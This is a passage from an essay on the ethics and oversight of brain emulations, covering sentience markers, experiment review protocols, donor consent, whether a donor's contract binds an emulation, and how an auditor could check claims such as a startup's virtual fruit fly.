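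An emulation's behaviour can mislead reviewers about what it feels. A programmer can make a virtual mouse squeal with a line of code, even if it feels nothing. A model of isolated cortex has no muscles, so it could not squeal whatever it felt. Some human patients are similarly unable to show what they feel, because they are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed.

Self-report looks more promising for human emulations, and Sandberg hopes to learn something by asking one whether it is conscious and in pain. But a faithful copy would claim to be conscious whether or not it was, and its operator could also change its answer. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company makes from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then adjusts until its goals suit the company. Emma might say she was happy to be filing taxes because engineers had shaped her attitudes to make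 her say so. A committee should therefore ask whether anyone has tuned the emulation's reports about itself. It should also take reports of distress more seriously than reports of contentment, since a company has a motive to produce only reports of contentment.

### Ranking experiments by hours of experience

A committee with many applications must decide which to examine first, and most of them will show no marker until the run begins. One method is to estimate how many hours of experience each protocol can be expected to create:

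expected hours = p × N × h × s

Here p is the probability that the model is sentient, N is the number of copies, h is the number of clock hours each copy runs, and s is the model's speed relative to a living brain. If s is 10, each copy goes through ten hours of activity in one clock hour. Suppose Larkfield wants to fit a mouse model by running 1,000 copies for 24 hours at ten times natural speed, and the committee puts p at 0.01. The result is 0.01 × 1,000 × 24 × 10, or 2,400 hours, which is 100 days of expected experience. The inputs in the table are invented to show the method.

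| Protocol | p | N | h | s | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, full parameter search | 0.01 | 1,000 | 24 | 10 | 2,400 |
| Fly, large parameter search | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Mouse, smaller and slower search | 0.01 | 100 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Whole human, one short run | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Part of human cortex, slow run | 0.02 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The method works best for comparing two versions of the same experiment, because p is the same for both and cancels out. The smaller mouse search scores a hundred times lower than the full one, whatever value the committee gives p. Larkfield gets a tenfold reduction from using fewer copies and another from running them more slowly. But the second reduction disappears if Larkfield runs each copy ten times as long to collect the same data, because each copy would then go through as many simulated hours as before.

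When two protocols use different animals, their ranking depends on p, the probability that the model is sentient, but a rough estimate of p is sometimes enough. Without p, the full mouse search comes to 240,000 hours and the fly search to 100,000. The mouse search therefore ranks higher unless the committee thinks a fly model is more than 2.4 times as likely to be sentient as a mouse model, and few people would think that.

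The committee cannot use the same calculation to justify an experiment. To conclude that a new drug was worth 2,400 hours of possible mouse experience, it would have to trust that figure, which depends on p, and nobody has measured p or knows how to. The full mouse search would score 24 hours if p were 0.0001 and 120,000 hours if p were 0.5. An applicant who could choose p could get almost any result, so the committee should set one value for each type of model and use it for every company.

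The expected figure also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. The copies in the mouse search are all of the same kind, so probably either all of them can feel or none can. With p at 0.01, there is about a 99 percent chance that the search creates no experience and a 1 percent chance that it creates 240,000 hours, or about 27 years. A committee might reasonably worry more about that 1 percent chance than about a certainty of 2,400 hours.

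Even the number of subjects, N, can be disputed, because philosophers disagree about whether two identical copies going through identical states have two experiences or one. *Replication Ethics* (2017) examines how much ethical weight such copies should carry. The candidates in a parameter search all differ, so this disagreement doesn't apply to them and a committee should count every one.

The human run in the table scores far below the fly search, a ranking most people would find absurd. The formula counts an hour of terror the same as an hour of idle wandering, and it leaves out harms such as confinement or deletion. A committee should therefore first decide how strictly to treat each kind of emulation, then use expected hours only to compare protocols of the same kind.

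### A graded protocol

The protocol below is an example, and no regulator or company has adopted it. It combines Sandberg's proposals, the markers above, and practices from animal research.

| | Fly | Mouse | Part of a human brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | One member reads a short notice | Full committee | Full committee, with a written case from the emulation's advocate | Refusal until laboratories can reliably build sound animal emulations |
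| Pain pathways | Leave out unless the study needs them | Off, unless the committee approves a test that needs them | Off, with a check for circuits that could cause distress by themselves | Off, with no painful tests |
| Stopping rule | Fixed end time | Automatic pause at signs of distress or seizure | Automatic pause at the first marker | Automatic pause at distress or on request |
| Copies | Number stated in the notice | Approved maximum, including restarts after crashes | One at a time | One |
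| After the run | Deletion allowed | Deletion allowed, unless a stopping rule ended the run | Pause until the committee decides | No deletion, and no long pauses |

The requirements for flies are light because the case for insect sentience is weaker and the law demands little for real insects, but they let a team learn to count copies, test its stopping rules and correct its mistakes where those mistakes probably do the least harm. *The case for emulating insect brains* presents insect emulation as an early opportunity to develop guidelines that will matter greatly if anyone emulates a human.

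For a mouse, the committee should also ask whether the experiment can achieve its purpose. According to his publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), Sandberg was concerned about how anyone would know that an emulation was accurate enough to be a useful scientific tool. If it weren't, any suffering would serve no scientific purpose. Larkfield could also reduce the number of whole-brain copies by fitting separate regions first and joining them only when each matches its recordings. Each early candidate would then be a fragment, which is less likely to feel anything than a complete mouse brain. The committee would have to check that the fragments did not contain circuits for distress.

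A person cannot enforce a stopping rule on a fast model. Ars Technica mentions that software brains could run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, an operator who took one second to press a button would leave the emulation in distress for more than 11 days of its own time. The software must pause itself, and the protocol should state its limits in the model's time. Reviewers have a good reason to require natural speed even where it does not reduce the expected hours, because it lets people watch and intervene.

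Larkfield's piece of cortex is harder to classify, because the principle of analogy requires an original to compare it with. The closest may be half of a brain that a surgeon has disconnected to treat severe epilepsy but left alive inside the skull. The disconnected half cannot report what it feels, but recordings from such tissue have shown slow waves like those of deep sleep. This suggests, but does not prove, that it feels little or nothing. If Larkfield's model showed similar slow waves, the committee could be somewhat reassured. If it showed patterns typical of a waking brain, the run should pause, even though a piece of cortex that size may lack the deeper structures that many scientists think feeling requires.

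With whole human emulations, the greatest danger may come before the emulation works properly. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma becomes roughly functional only after the equivalent of several million years of processing, and her mind then resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Making her coherent takes another million or so years of trial and error. The story is fiction, but the order of events is plausible because engineers would have to adjust a complicated model many times before it worked. A committee that reviewed only the finished Emma would miss most of what could have hurt her. Reviewers should therefore refuse the first attempt at a human emulation until laboratories can build working animal emulations without a long period of damaged versions. The donor's consent would be a separate condition.

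Chomanski also asks who would control the emulation. He imagines a child with an indestructible implant that lets one other person change her moods, lower her intelligence or kill her at the press of a button. He thinks creating her would be acceptable if everyone always acted justly, but wrong in a world of sadists. Real people are somewhere in between, so he thinks the answer depends on what restrains them, and he doubts that ethics committees would be enough. That is a reason to build some limits into the software and hardware, such as requiring two people from different organisations to approve any change to a human emulation, so that upholding a committee's decision depends less on the good character of whoever is on duty.

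Pausing is usually safer than deletion because it is reversible. A paused emulation goes through no mental states, so it presumably feels nothing while the committee investigates. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that deleting the last copy of an emulated human brain would provoke the same revulsion as killing a person. If someone can restore the emulation from another copy, the loss seems at worst like damage to property. But this holds only if the backup is up to date. Sandberg speaks of "partial deaths", in which an emulation loses whatever has happened since its last backup. This may matter little for a mouse, since laboratories routinely kill mice painlessly, but a person who lost a year would have a serious complaint.

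After a run that may have caused distress, the committee should require a full copy of the emulation's state at the moment the run stopped. Saving thousands of complete states takes a lot of storage, so a laboratory might prefer to keep only the starting state and a log of inputs, from which the software can recompute the rest. But recomputing the final state would mean running the same events again, and the emulation might suffer them a second time.

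A long pause can also harm a human emulation. Sandberg's list of concerns includes perpetual hibernation, and Gizmodo reports that he has asked whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can interact with society. Someone paused for 20 years would feel no time pass, but her friends would have aged and some would have died. A laboratory that could not afford to keep an emulated person running should not create one.

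### An existing voluntary code

No law requires a company to submit such a protocol, but it could commit to something similar by adopting an existing code. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, propose five principles on research objectives, procedures, knowledge sharing and public communication, and ask organisations to commit to them publicly and voluntarily. The principles address AI in general, but the same concerns apply to emulation. PRISM is one organisation that has adopted the code. The first principle, as given in PRISM's *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, is that organisations should prioritise research on understanding and assessing AI consciousness, to prevent the mistreatment and suffering of conscious systems and to understand the benefits and risks.

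Butlin and Lappas think that even an organisation with no interest in consciousness needs a policy. This applies especially to emulation companies, which may want a model for drug testing or computing and regard any feelings it has as an accident. The signatories of an open letter accompanying the paper included the academic Sir Anthony Finkelstein and AI professionals at companies such as Amazon and the advertising group WPP (Taipei Times, 2025), but an employee's signature does not bind an employer. Lappas is affiliated with a company, Conscium, as well as a university, so the code comes partly from the industry it would guide.

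The code's principles are also too general for a committee to check. A lab could claim to prevent suffering by silencing the pain pathways in every mouse run, or just by posting a statement on its website. A committee could ask each applicant to adopt the code publicly and attach a graded protocol that gives the maximum number of copies, the markers to be monitored, and the readings that would stop a run. If Larkfield promised to run no more than 1,000 copies and then ran 5,000, an outsider with access to its records could show that it had broken its promise.

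## Can a person consent to being emulated, and can the emulation refuse?

The engineer whose brain Larkfield sliced had signed one form, leaving his brain "for medical research". An emulation needs three separate consents. The donor has to agree to give the brain, cells or recordings. He also has to agree to the company building an emulation from them, since he might welcome pathologists studying his brain but object to a working copy. Somebody also has to agree to what the company does with the emulation once it runs, including the experiments, the number of copies and any work they do.

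The donor can agree to the donation and to the building of the emulation, but his agreement to later experiments does not automatically count as the emulation's. Consent to an experiment normally comes from the person who undergoes it, who can withdraw it partway through. If an emulation can feel, it is the one undergoing the experiment, not the donor. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) assumes that an emulation starts with the donor's memories, personality and values and then changes with its own experiences. If so, the donor's wishes predict fairly well what the emulation will accept at first, but less well over time. Even a perfect prediction would not replace the emulation's own consent, just as a surgeon asks a patient who is awake even if his wife knows exactly what he would say.

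Larkfield's model of a few cubic centimetres of cortex cannot agree or refuse, so only the donor's instructions and the committee's limits protect it. The arguments below about refusal concern an emulation complete enough to understand a question.

### What tissue banks ask donors

Tissue banks have long had to ask people to agree to research that nobody has planned yet. Most use generic consent, also known as broad consent. The table lists the alternatives from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and from de Jongh, Massey and colleagues' 2022 review of 62 publications, *Organoids*, and adds the main weakness of each for emulation.

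| Model | What the donor agrees to | Weakness for emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One named project, with a new request for each later one | A dead donor cannot answer new requests |
| Generic | A wide range of future research, without details | The donor may never have imagined an emulation |
| Tiered | The uses she picks from a list | The list omits whatever nobody has thought of |
| Dynamic | Choices she can change through continuing contact | The contact ends when she dies |
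| Governance | The rules for choosing projects and protecting donors | She has to trust whoever applies the rules |

Donors disagree about how much control they want. In one study reviewed by de Jongh and colleagues, most people who had given tissue for organoid research found generic consent insufficient. But in a British public dialogue in 2017, some participants thought that dynamic or tiered consent might discourage them from taking part. Repeated requests also cost money and can overwhelm donors with information. In another study in the review, some of the 28 patients and lay people interviewed feared that a brain organoid would reveal personal things, such as the donor's emotions. The reviewers treat this as a misunderstanding, but it would be reasonable to fear this of a complete emulation.

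Dynamic consent would work well for Larkfield's living volunteer, because the company can ask her again when its plans change. The engineer needed to give specific consent to emulation while he was alive and to approve the rules for any later decisions.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that consent forms tell donors their tissue may become neural organoids, where that use is realistically foreseeable. It also wants donors to hear about the uses they may care about most, including commercial use, genetic analysis, transplants of human material into animals, and treatments. It does not go as far as recommending dynamic consent, because the evidence about donors' wishes is mixed. If the same condition applied to emulation, a hospital tissue bank could fairly argue that it cannot foresee that use yet, but a company that exists to emulate brains could not.

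### Henrietta Lacks and the limits of withdrawal

In 1951 a doctor at Johns Hopkins Hospital took a sample of Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour while treating her, and the hospital passed it to a researcher without asking her. She died that October, aged 31. Her cells, known as HeLa, became the first human cells to divide indefinitely in a laboratory. The researcher gave them away, other scientists used them in work on the polio vaccine, and companies later grew and sold them. Her family learned of this only in the 1970s.

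Henrietta Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supplier, in 2021, arguing that the company had unjustly enriched itself by selling cells it knew doctors had taken without consent. Thermo Fisher replied that the claim came too late, and the two sides settled in 2023 on confidential terms. The estate has also sued drug companies, including Novartis. Although a settlement can pay the family, it cannot recover cells that had spread to laboratories around the world over the previous seventy years.

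Unlike Lacks, who agreed to nothing, the engineer at least signed a form, but the engineer's scan could still become a product the same way her cells did. Her cells passed to new holders who had made no promise to her, and the people who eventually made money from them had never met her. A scan can pass from one holder to the next much faster than a cell line can.

Withdrawal fails for similar reasons. De Jongh and colleagues point out that once a bank has removed every link between a sample and a name, it cannot find the sample when the donor changes her mind. A bank can destroy its own vials of a cell line, but not those it has sent to other laboratories. A company can delete its own copy of a file but cannot show that nobody else has one. Encryption helps a little, because if an outside trustee holds the key, destroying it makes every encrypted copy useless, including copies the company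 has lost track of. But the company has to decrypt the file to run the emulation, and anyone who copies the decrypted file doesn't need the key.

Withdrawing consent to a complete human emulation could itself do harm. The Human Genome Project warned its DNA donors that they could not later remove their sequences from the public database. Feygin and colleagues ask whether a donor could retract an upload once it functions as a separate individual, and warn that ethics rules might forbid switching it off. The rules should forbid this if the emulation might be sentient. The donor's right to have everything destroyed should therefore end when the emulation is first run. After that, she could still forbid new copies but could not order the emulation's deletion.

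### Nectome in 2018 and 2026

Under Nectome's original plan, consenting to preservation would have meant consenting to die. MIT Technology Review reported that in 2018 the company intended to connect terminally ill customers to a heart-lung machine and pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of their necks while they were alive under general anaesthesia. The embalming would have killed them. Nectome believed that California's assisted dying law would allow this, and 25 people had paid refundable $10,000 deposits to join a waiting list.

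The company had already tried its method on a human brain. That February it obtained an elderly woman's body through a business that arranges body donations to science, preserved her brain two and a half hours after her death and had it sliced for imaging. A founder described the work as a trial run for the commercial service. The team considered showing investors a picture of her brain but was leaning against it. Someone who donates her body to science may not object to any of this, but nobody can tell from a generic donation form.

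Nectome's critics included an ally, Ken Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation. He said he would probably choose the procedure himself if he were terminally ill, but he wanted Nectome to publish its protocol in a medical journal before selling anything, so that doctors and ethicists could debate it. He feared that the company could appear to be enticing people to kill themselves, and thought the paid waiting list might already have crossed a line. Michael Hendricks, who had called revival a false hope, also objected that future generations would have to look after the brains.

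The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was involved with Nectome through the laboratory of one of its professors, Edward Boyden, which was receiving about a third of the company's $960,000 federal grant. The Swedish neuroscientist Sten Linnarsson said that MIT's involvement lent the company credibility and made it more likely that "some people actually kill themselves to donate their brains", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *MIT Media Lab halts relationship with startup Nectome over storing their brains* (2018). MIT ended the subcontract in April 2018, citing the scientific premises of the company's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements (MIT Media Lab, *The Media Lab and Nectome*). MIT also thought nobody yet knew whether any method preserves all the molecules involved in memory and the mind, according to Korosec's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the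 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (2018).

A founder then told Live Science that Nectome had never given embalming fluids to a living animal or human and did not plan to. That is hard to reconcile with the plan MIT Technology Review had just described, so a customer who had paid a deposit would have had trouble saying what she had agreed to.

The 2026 offer separates dying from preservation. The client dies under Oregon's aid-in-dying law, which is open to non-residents and requires two doctors to confirm that a patient is terminally ill and able to decide. Nectome's staff begin preservation only after legal death but must start within twelve minutes of it, so clients have to schedule their deaths. The list price starts at $250,000, and one commenter on *Less Dead* was considering a pre-sale at $100,000. When the announcement appeared in March, Nectome had preserved no clients, though it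 hoped to gain accreditation and start this year. Its latest evidence came from five pigs. Another commenter pointed out that the procedure had failed in the first two because of a misplaced tube, and that nobody had yet peer-reviewed the results.

Nectome now asks its clients better questions than the ones on the engineer's form. According to *Less Dead*, clients can forbid revival by destructive uploading, in which scanning destroys the brain. They can also allow it only after 100 years, or only after a thousand other people have tried it and liked it. They can choose in advance to be cremated if Nectome is about to lose custody of their bodies. These choices cover whether anyone may build an emulation, but not what the emulation may have to do afterwards.

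The pre-sales are also transferable. A buyer can name the person Nectome will preserve, so a son could pay and name his mother. The company promises to discuss her preferences with her. Somebody independent should also speak to her alone, because she would have to choose the date of her death.

### Consent when nobody knows the odds

Consent to brain preservation is possible even though nobody can state the chance of revival. Doctors usually tell patients a treatment's chance of success, but people also join early drug trials when nobody knows whether the drug will help them, and their consent is valid as long as they understand this. False confidence is a bigger problem. Nectome admits that it cannot revive anyone, but it also writes that "we can be confident that preservation actually works", meaning that the brain's structure survives. A dying person could easily read that as a promise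 of revival.

Reviving a preserved client depends on at least five conditions. The preservation method has to keep whatever makes up memory and personality, the body has to stay cold and undisturbed, somebody has to invent a revival method, somebody has to decide to use it on her, and the result has to be conscious and in some sense her. If she gives each condition a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 3 percent. If she gives each one 90 percent, it is about 59 percent. Nobody can check either set of guesses, so a company should list the conditions and explain which have evidence behind them, without giving an overall figure.

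A consent form for brain preservation should also warn that someone might revive the buyer as a damaged emulation, or as a sound one controlled by an owner she never chose. She may otherwise think that the worst result is staying dead, which would have happened anyway. I would consider her consent uninformed if the form left out these outcomes, however carefully it described the chemistry.

Buben explains in *Dying to Live* that people who want to be preserved have a reason to control when they die, because preservation would ideally happen before cells seriously deteriorate. He identifies circumstances in which they might be justified in asking for help to die. A patient with five months left gives up much more by dying early than one with only a few bad days left, and her doctors may have underestimated how long she has. Before prescribing lethal drugs, a doctor should therefore ask whether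 she would still want to die that day if preservation were not available. If she would not, her decision depends on the chance that preservation will work, which nobody knows.

Doctors have little guidance on such requests. The medical information service epocrates reports on a survey of 334 American physicians in October 2025. The researchers argue that legal ambiguity and physicians' openness to preservation are reasons to create clearer clinical and legal frameworks. The lead researcher thinks much of doctors' hesitancy comes from unfamiliarity with the science. Some doctors, though, might understand the science well and still hesitate over the timing.

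### Does the donor's contract bind the emulation?

Suppose a translator signs a contract with Larkfield. The company will emulate her for free, and in return the emulation will translate documents for ten years. On its second day, the emulation asks to stop.

Larkfield could argue that the emulation is the translator. People change a lot in ten years and still have to honour their contracts. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character, connects a person to her later self. An accurate emulation would have that connection to the translator, and would remember signing. It would probably also want to keep her savings and copyrights, and it can hardly claim those if it denies being bound by her promises.

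*Replication Ethics*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, gives a reason to be cautious about this argument. Before anyone understood genetics, a man was a child's father if he behaved like one and others accepted him as one. DNA then added a fact that many people consider important, although others still define fatherhood by the role. A future theory of consciousness might similarly show that a person can have only one successor, or that a copy on an ordinary computer is somebody else.

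The emulation has a right to stop work whichever side is correct. If it is a new person, it never signed anything. If it is the translator, it has her rights as well as her duties, and courts in England and America generally award money rather than force people to perform personal services. Research participants can also leave a study regardless of what they signed. Larkfield could not have forced the translator herself to work, so it cannot use her signature to force her emulation to work.

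If the emulation is the same person as the translator, Larkfield might still have a claim for the cost of making it. But the company should not be able to collect by forcing the emulation to work or threatening to switch it off. It would also be absurd for the contract to bind everyone who remembered signing it, because Larkfield could then make a thousand emulations and obtain ten thousand years of work from one signature.

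No court has ruled on these questions, and existing law would probably treat the emulation as the company's software. Feygin and colleagues argue that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, would arguably cover research on an emulation because the emulation is identifiable human data. Under that reading, the declaration would mainly protect the donor. The emulation would have its own right to withdraw only if it counted as a research subject.

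People may still pay for an emulation that can quit, since employers train people who can quit and keep them by offering decent conditions. A more serious objection is the cost of supporting an emulation after it stops work. A volunteer who leaves a drug trial goes home, but an emulation depends on the company's computers, so a right to refuse means little if refusal leads to deletion. The company should set aside money for this support before the first run, even if it then makes fewer emulations.

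### Refusals and copies

A company can also make refusal less likely by choosing whom it emulates. Feygin and colleagues want the first donor to be passive and averse to conflict, because they expect an emulation to become superintelligent and possibly dangerous. The same traits would make the emulation less likely to object to mistreatment. Their other proposals protect the donor better. They would exclude the research team and its relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. They would also require a training period like the one-year course for early astronauts, partly so that candidates with doubts could drop out in time.

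Larkfield could also get around an emulation's refusal by returning it to an earlier state, rewording the request and asking again. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting a yes, the chance of at least one yes is 64 percent after 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and more than 99 percent after 100. A recorded yes is therefore not good evidence of consent unless an outsider can see how many times the company asked.

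Whether one copy can consent for others depends on how far they have diverged. In a thought experiment, Kent compares running the life of one woman, Alice, many times with running many different lives. His copies are deterministic and live in identical surroundings, so they all make the same choices, and asking a second Alice would reveal nothing new. But Larkfield would want its copies to translate different documents, so they would begin to diverge on the first page. Kent also notes that copying one emulation would probably cost less than scanning many people, which gives a company a reason to find one agreeable worker and copy her repeatedly.

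The translator's emulation might agree on Monday to let Larkfield make 100 copies of it, each of which would work for a day and then be deleted. On Tuesday every copy would remember agreeing. This consent would be better than the donor's, because the emulation would know what its life was like and could expect to find itself among the copies. But a patient who agrees to an operation on Monday can still refuse it on Tuesday, and each copy should be able to refuse too. Monday's agreement would allow Larkfield to make the copies, but Larkfield would still have no permission to delete a copy that objected.

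### What a donor agreement should contain

A donor cannot consent in advance for the emulation, but she can make the company accept limits as a condition of receiving her brain or her data. An agreement for a possible human emulation would need at least these clauses:

1. The donor signs separately for donation, for building an emulation and for each permitted use, and the company treats a blank as a refusal.
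2. The company lists the conditions for success and the evidence for each, describes the bad outcomes, and discloses who may profit.
3. An independent person interviews the donor alone. If she plans an assisted death, her doctors consider that request separately from the sale.
4. The company accepts no donations from its staff or their relatives.
5. Until the first run, the donor can withdraw and have the company destroy her material and files. Afterwards she can forbid new copies and new uses, but cannot order a deletion.
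6. Anyone who receives the tissue, scan or model first accepts the same terms, and the company keeps a list of recipients. A separate clause covers custody if the company becomes insolvent.
7. Nothing the donor signs obliges an emulation to work or take part in research.
8. When an emulation refuses, the company pauses that use for all copies made from the same state, reports the refusal to an outside body, and does not restart any of them to ask again. The stopping rules in the research protocol apply as well.
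9. Before the first run, the company sets aside enough money to support an emulation that refuses to work.
10. The donor names someone to enforce the agreement after her death, and the company pays for a different person, whom it does not choose, to represent the emulation.

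## How could an outside auditor check what a company is running?

An ethics committee can cap the number of copies a company runs, and a donor can forbid new uses of her scan, but neither will know whether the company complied unless somebody checks. An outside auditor would have to establish first what the company's model is and then what the company did with it. The kind of model matters because a fly, a mouse and a piece of human cortex require different precautions. In March 2026 a virtual fruit fly from Eon Systems showed that even specialists struggle to judge a model when they have little more than a video.

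### What Eon connected to what

The video, posted by Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, showed a fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning itself and eating banana, next to a brain flickering with activity. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

The brain was a model that Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and his colleagues had published in 2024, based on the connectome of an adult fly. It had more than 125,000 neurons according to Eon's launch text, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi Behavior Brain Upload*, and about 140,000 according to Eon Systems' later technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Each simulated neuron builds up charge from incoming signals, gradually leaks it, and fires and resets if the charge gets high enough.

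Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same settings. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. They had to simplify because a wiring map does not show how strong or slow a synapse is. The model also cannot learn or get hungry.

The body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints, and Eon slightly modified its ready-made walking controllers. Brain and body exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust settles on the fly's antennae, the software activates the touch neurons there, and the activity spreads through the brain model. Eon's code then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. If the ones for grooming are active, a controller brushes the forelegs over the antennae, which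 changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used a small number of them. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord then turn a command such as "walk" into coordinated movements of six legs, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Eon modelled none of these neurons, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each command would affect the body. The flickering brain activity in the video came from a separate model of the visual system, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Eon described that activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

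### What the company claimed and what critics found

Eon was much more cautious in its technical post than in its announcement. In the post, it described the fly as a platform for research and demonstration and said the results did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce everything a fly does. Andregg had mentioned some limits from the start, including the fly's inability to form long-term memories, but he stood by the word "uploaded". TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, quotes him as saying the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" and can smell, see and taste. After hearing the experts' criticisms, he conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica and said uploading came in levels.

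The main criticism was that most of the fly's behaviour came from the body's controllers rather than the brain. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon could have replaced the brain with a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and the video would have looked much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation added that even a random signal could produce fly-like behaviour, because the controllers turn almost any input into a proper step.

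Nobody outside Eon could interpret the accuracy figures either. Andregg put the accuracy of the uploaded fly's behaviour at 91 percent. The launch text said Shiu's earlier model, which had no body, predicted movements with 95 percent accuracy, while Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* reported 95 percent as the match between virtual and real neurons' firing. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that Eon's technical post did not explain the 91 percent. Such a figure means little without a comparison, because if a fly spent 90 percent of its time walking, a program that always answered "walking" would be 90 percent accurate.

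Published accounts disagree about how Eon built the fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that the company had used deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to join the parts. Eon's own account describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained to imitate real flies. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part. An auditor with access to the unpublished code could have settled the question quickly.

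Ken Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation said he had privately advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). He called this his most important advice and said Eon had not followed it. Eon's advisers also include Anders Sandberg, who proposed treating an emulated animal like the original. A company can therefore consult some of the best-informed people in the field and still publish a claim they would reject, because advisers cannot force it to disclose anything.

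Other projects have the same problem. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the male fly map, which includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. Soon afterward, in September 2026, hobbyists were posting videos of fly brains that seemed to play computer games. Mineault examined the code he could find and found that most of those demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. One hobbyist, whose fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others. In several projects, a flexible trained program produced the behavior and the wiring hardly mattered.

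### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, neuroscientists at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which describes a deliberately absurd model connecting a worm's brain to a fly's body. The worm, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons and no legs. The researchers wired signals from the fly body's 148 sensors at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 actuators that moved the fly's legs.

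They then trained that network by deep reinforcement learning to copy the joint movements of real walking flies. They left the worm's connections unchanged, so all the learning took place in the added network. The result walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordinated legs. Brunton and colleagues nevertheless called it "biologically meaningless", because nothing in a worm's brain controls legs.

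The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* with its reviews in August 2026. The editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but they wanted more analysis. One reviewer pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had to refute a target that had not been defined, because Eon had published no scientific paper and little about its methods. Brunton and colleagues also say that a randomly connected network could do the worm brain's job equally well, but they had not tried one. The same reviewer asked them to add that control or one in which the worm's connections are shuffled.

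Two reviewers doubted that the model was entirely meaningless. A worm's wriggling and a fly's walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's wiring might supply a useful rhythm. One of these reviewers also asked how the researchers could have known that their model was bad if they had not built it that way. If they had put a fly's brain in the middle and connected the senses properly, could they have found out by examining the trained model? An auditor would face the same problem.

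The sphinx shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain, so an auditor who watched only the virtual animal could wrongly conclude that its brain was realistic. It does not show that Eon's brain model was useless. Eon says that it chose the links by hand, whereas the sphinx had a trained network that could compensate for almost anything. Shiu's model had also correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain sensations.

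### Comparing the model with a living brain

An auditor should first run the company's demonstration twice, once with the company's brain model and once with a random network of the same size, keeping the body and the trained parts unchanged. If a virtual mouse, for example, finds the cheese equally well both times, its behaviour provides no evidence about the brain model. If it does much better with the company's model, the model's wiring is contributing something, but the auditor would not yet know whether it works as it does in a real mouse.

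An auditor could test how closely a model matches a real brain by comparing its internal activity with recordings from living animals that the company had not used to fit it. For example, a ring of neurons in the fly's brain acts as a compass, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The auditor could turn the virtual fly and see whether the activity moves in the same way. The model of the visual system that Eon borrowed had already passed similar tests, and its predictions matched real recordings in dozens of experiments.

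The auditor should also examine the model at rest. The Carboncopies Foundation wants an emulation's internal activity to match the living brain's even when the animal is not performing a task. If a demonstration has only one obvious action at each moment, almost any brain model will seem to choose correctly. Resting activity is harder to fake because no ready-made controller produces it.

These comparisons depend on recordings, which cover only part of any brain, so a model could match the living brain wherever scientists have measured it and be wrong everywhere else. Larkfield has no recordings from the engineer's cortex, so an auditor could compare the model only with general patterns from other people, such as the rhythms that surgeons record in epilepsy patients. That might expose a very poor model, but it could not confirm that the model is a faithful copy of the engineer's brain.

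There is also no agreed threshold for how faithful an emulation must be. Eon says it is drafting a framework for describing fidelity, and the Carboncopies Foundation is developing a public challenge for the same purpose. An auditor could learn from both but should not judge a company by a standard the company wrote.

A poor match does not settle the welfare question either. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious, while Andregg thinks his is conscious to some degree, and neither offers a measurement that could decide it. The committee can relax its conditions if the auditor finds that a "mouse" is a scripted body whose simulated brain doesn't control it, but it should keep them if she finds a rough but working mouse brain, because a damaged brain might still suffer.

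### Which records the auditor would inspect

After establishing what the model is, the auditor would check how the company uses it. The table lists what she would need from Larkfield.

| Record | What she compares it with | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of each brain, scan and recording | Delivery papers and the previous holder's own list | Larkfield obtained data from someone who had no right to pass it on |
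| Consents | The donor's signed choices, use by use | Larkfield built an emulation from a brain given only for dissection |
| Register of runs | The approved plan, including speed, length and stopping rules | A run went on after it should have paused |
| Copies and saved states | The approved maximum and the contents of the storage system | Staff kept or ran extra copies |
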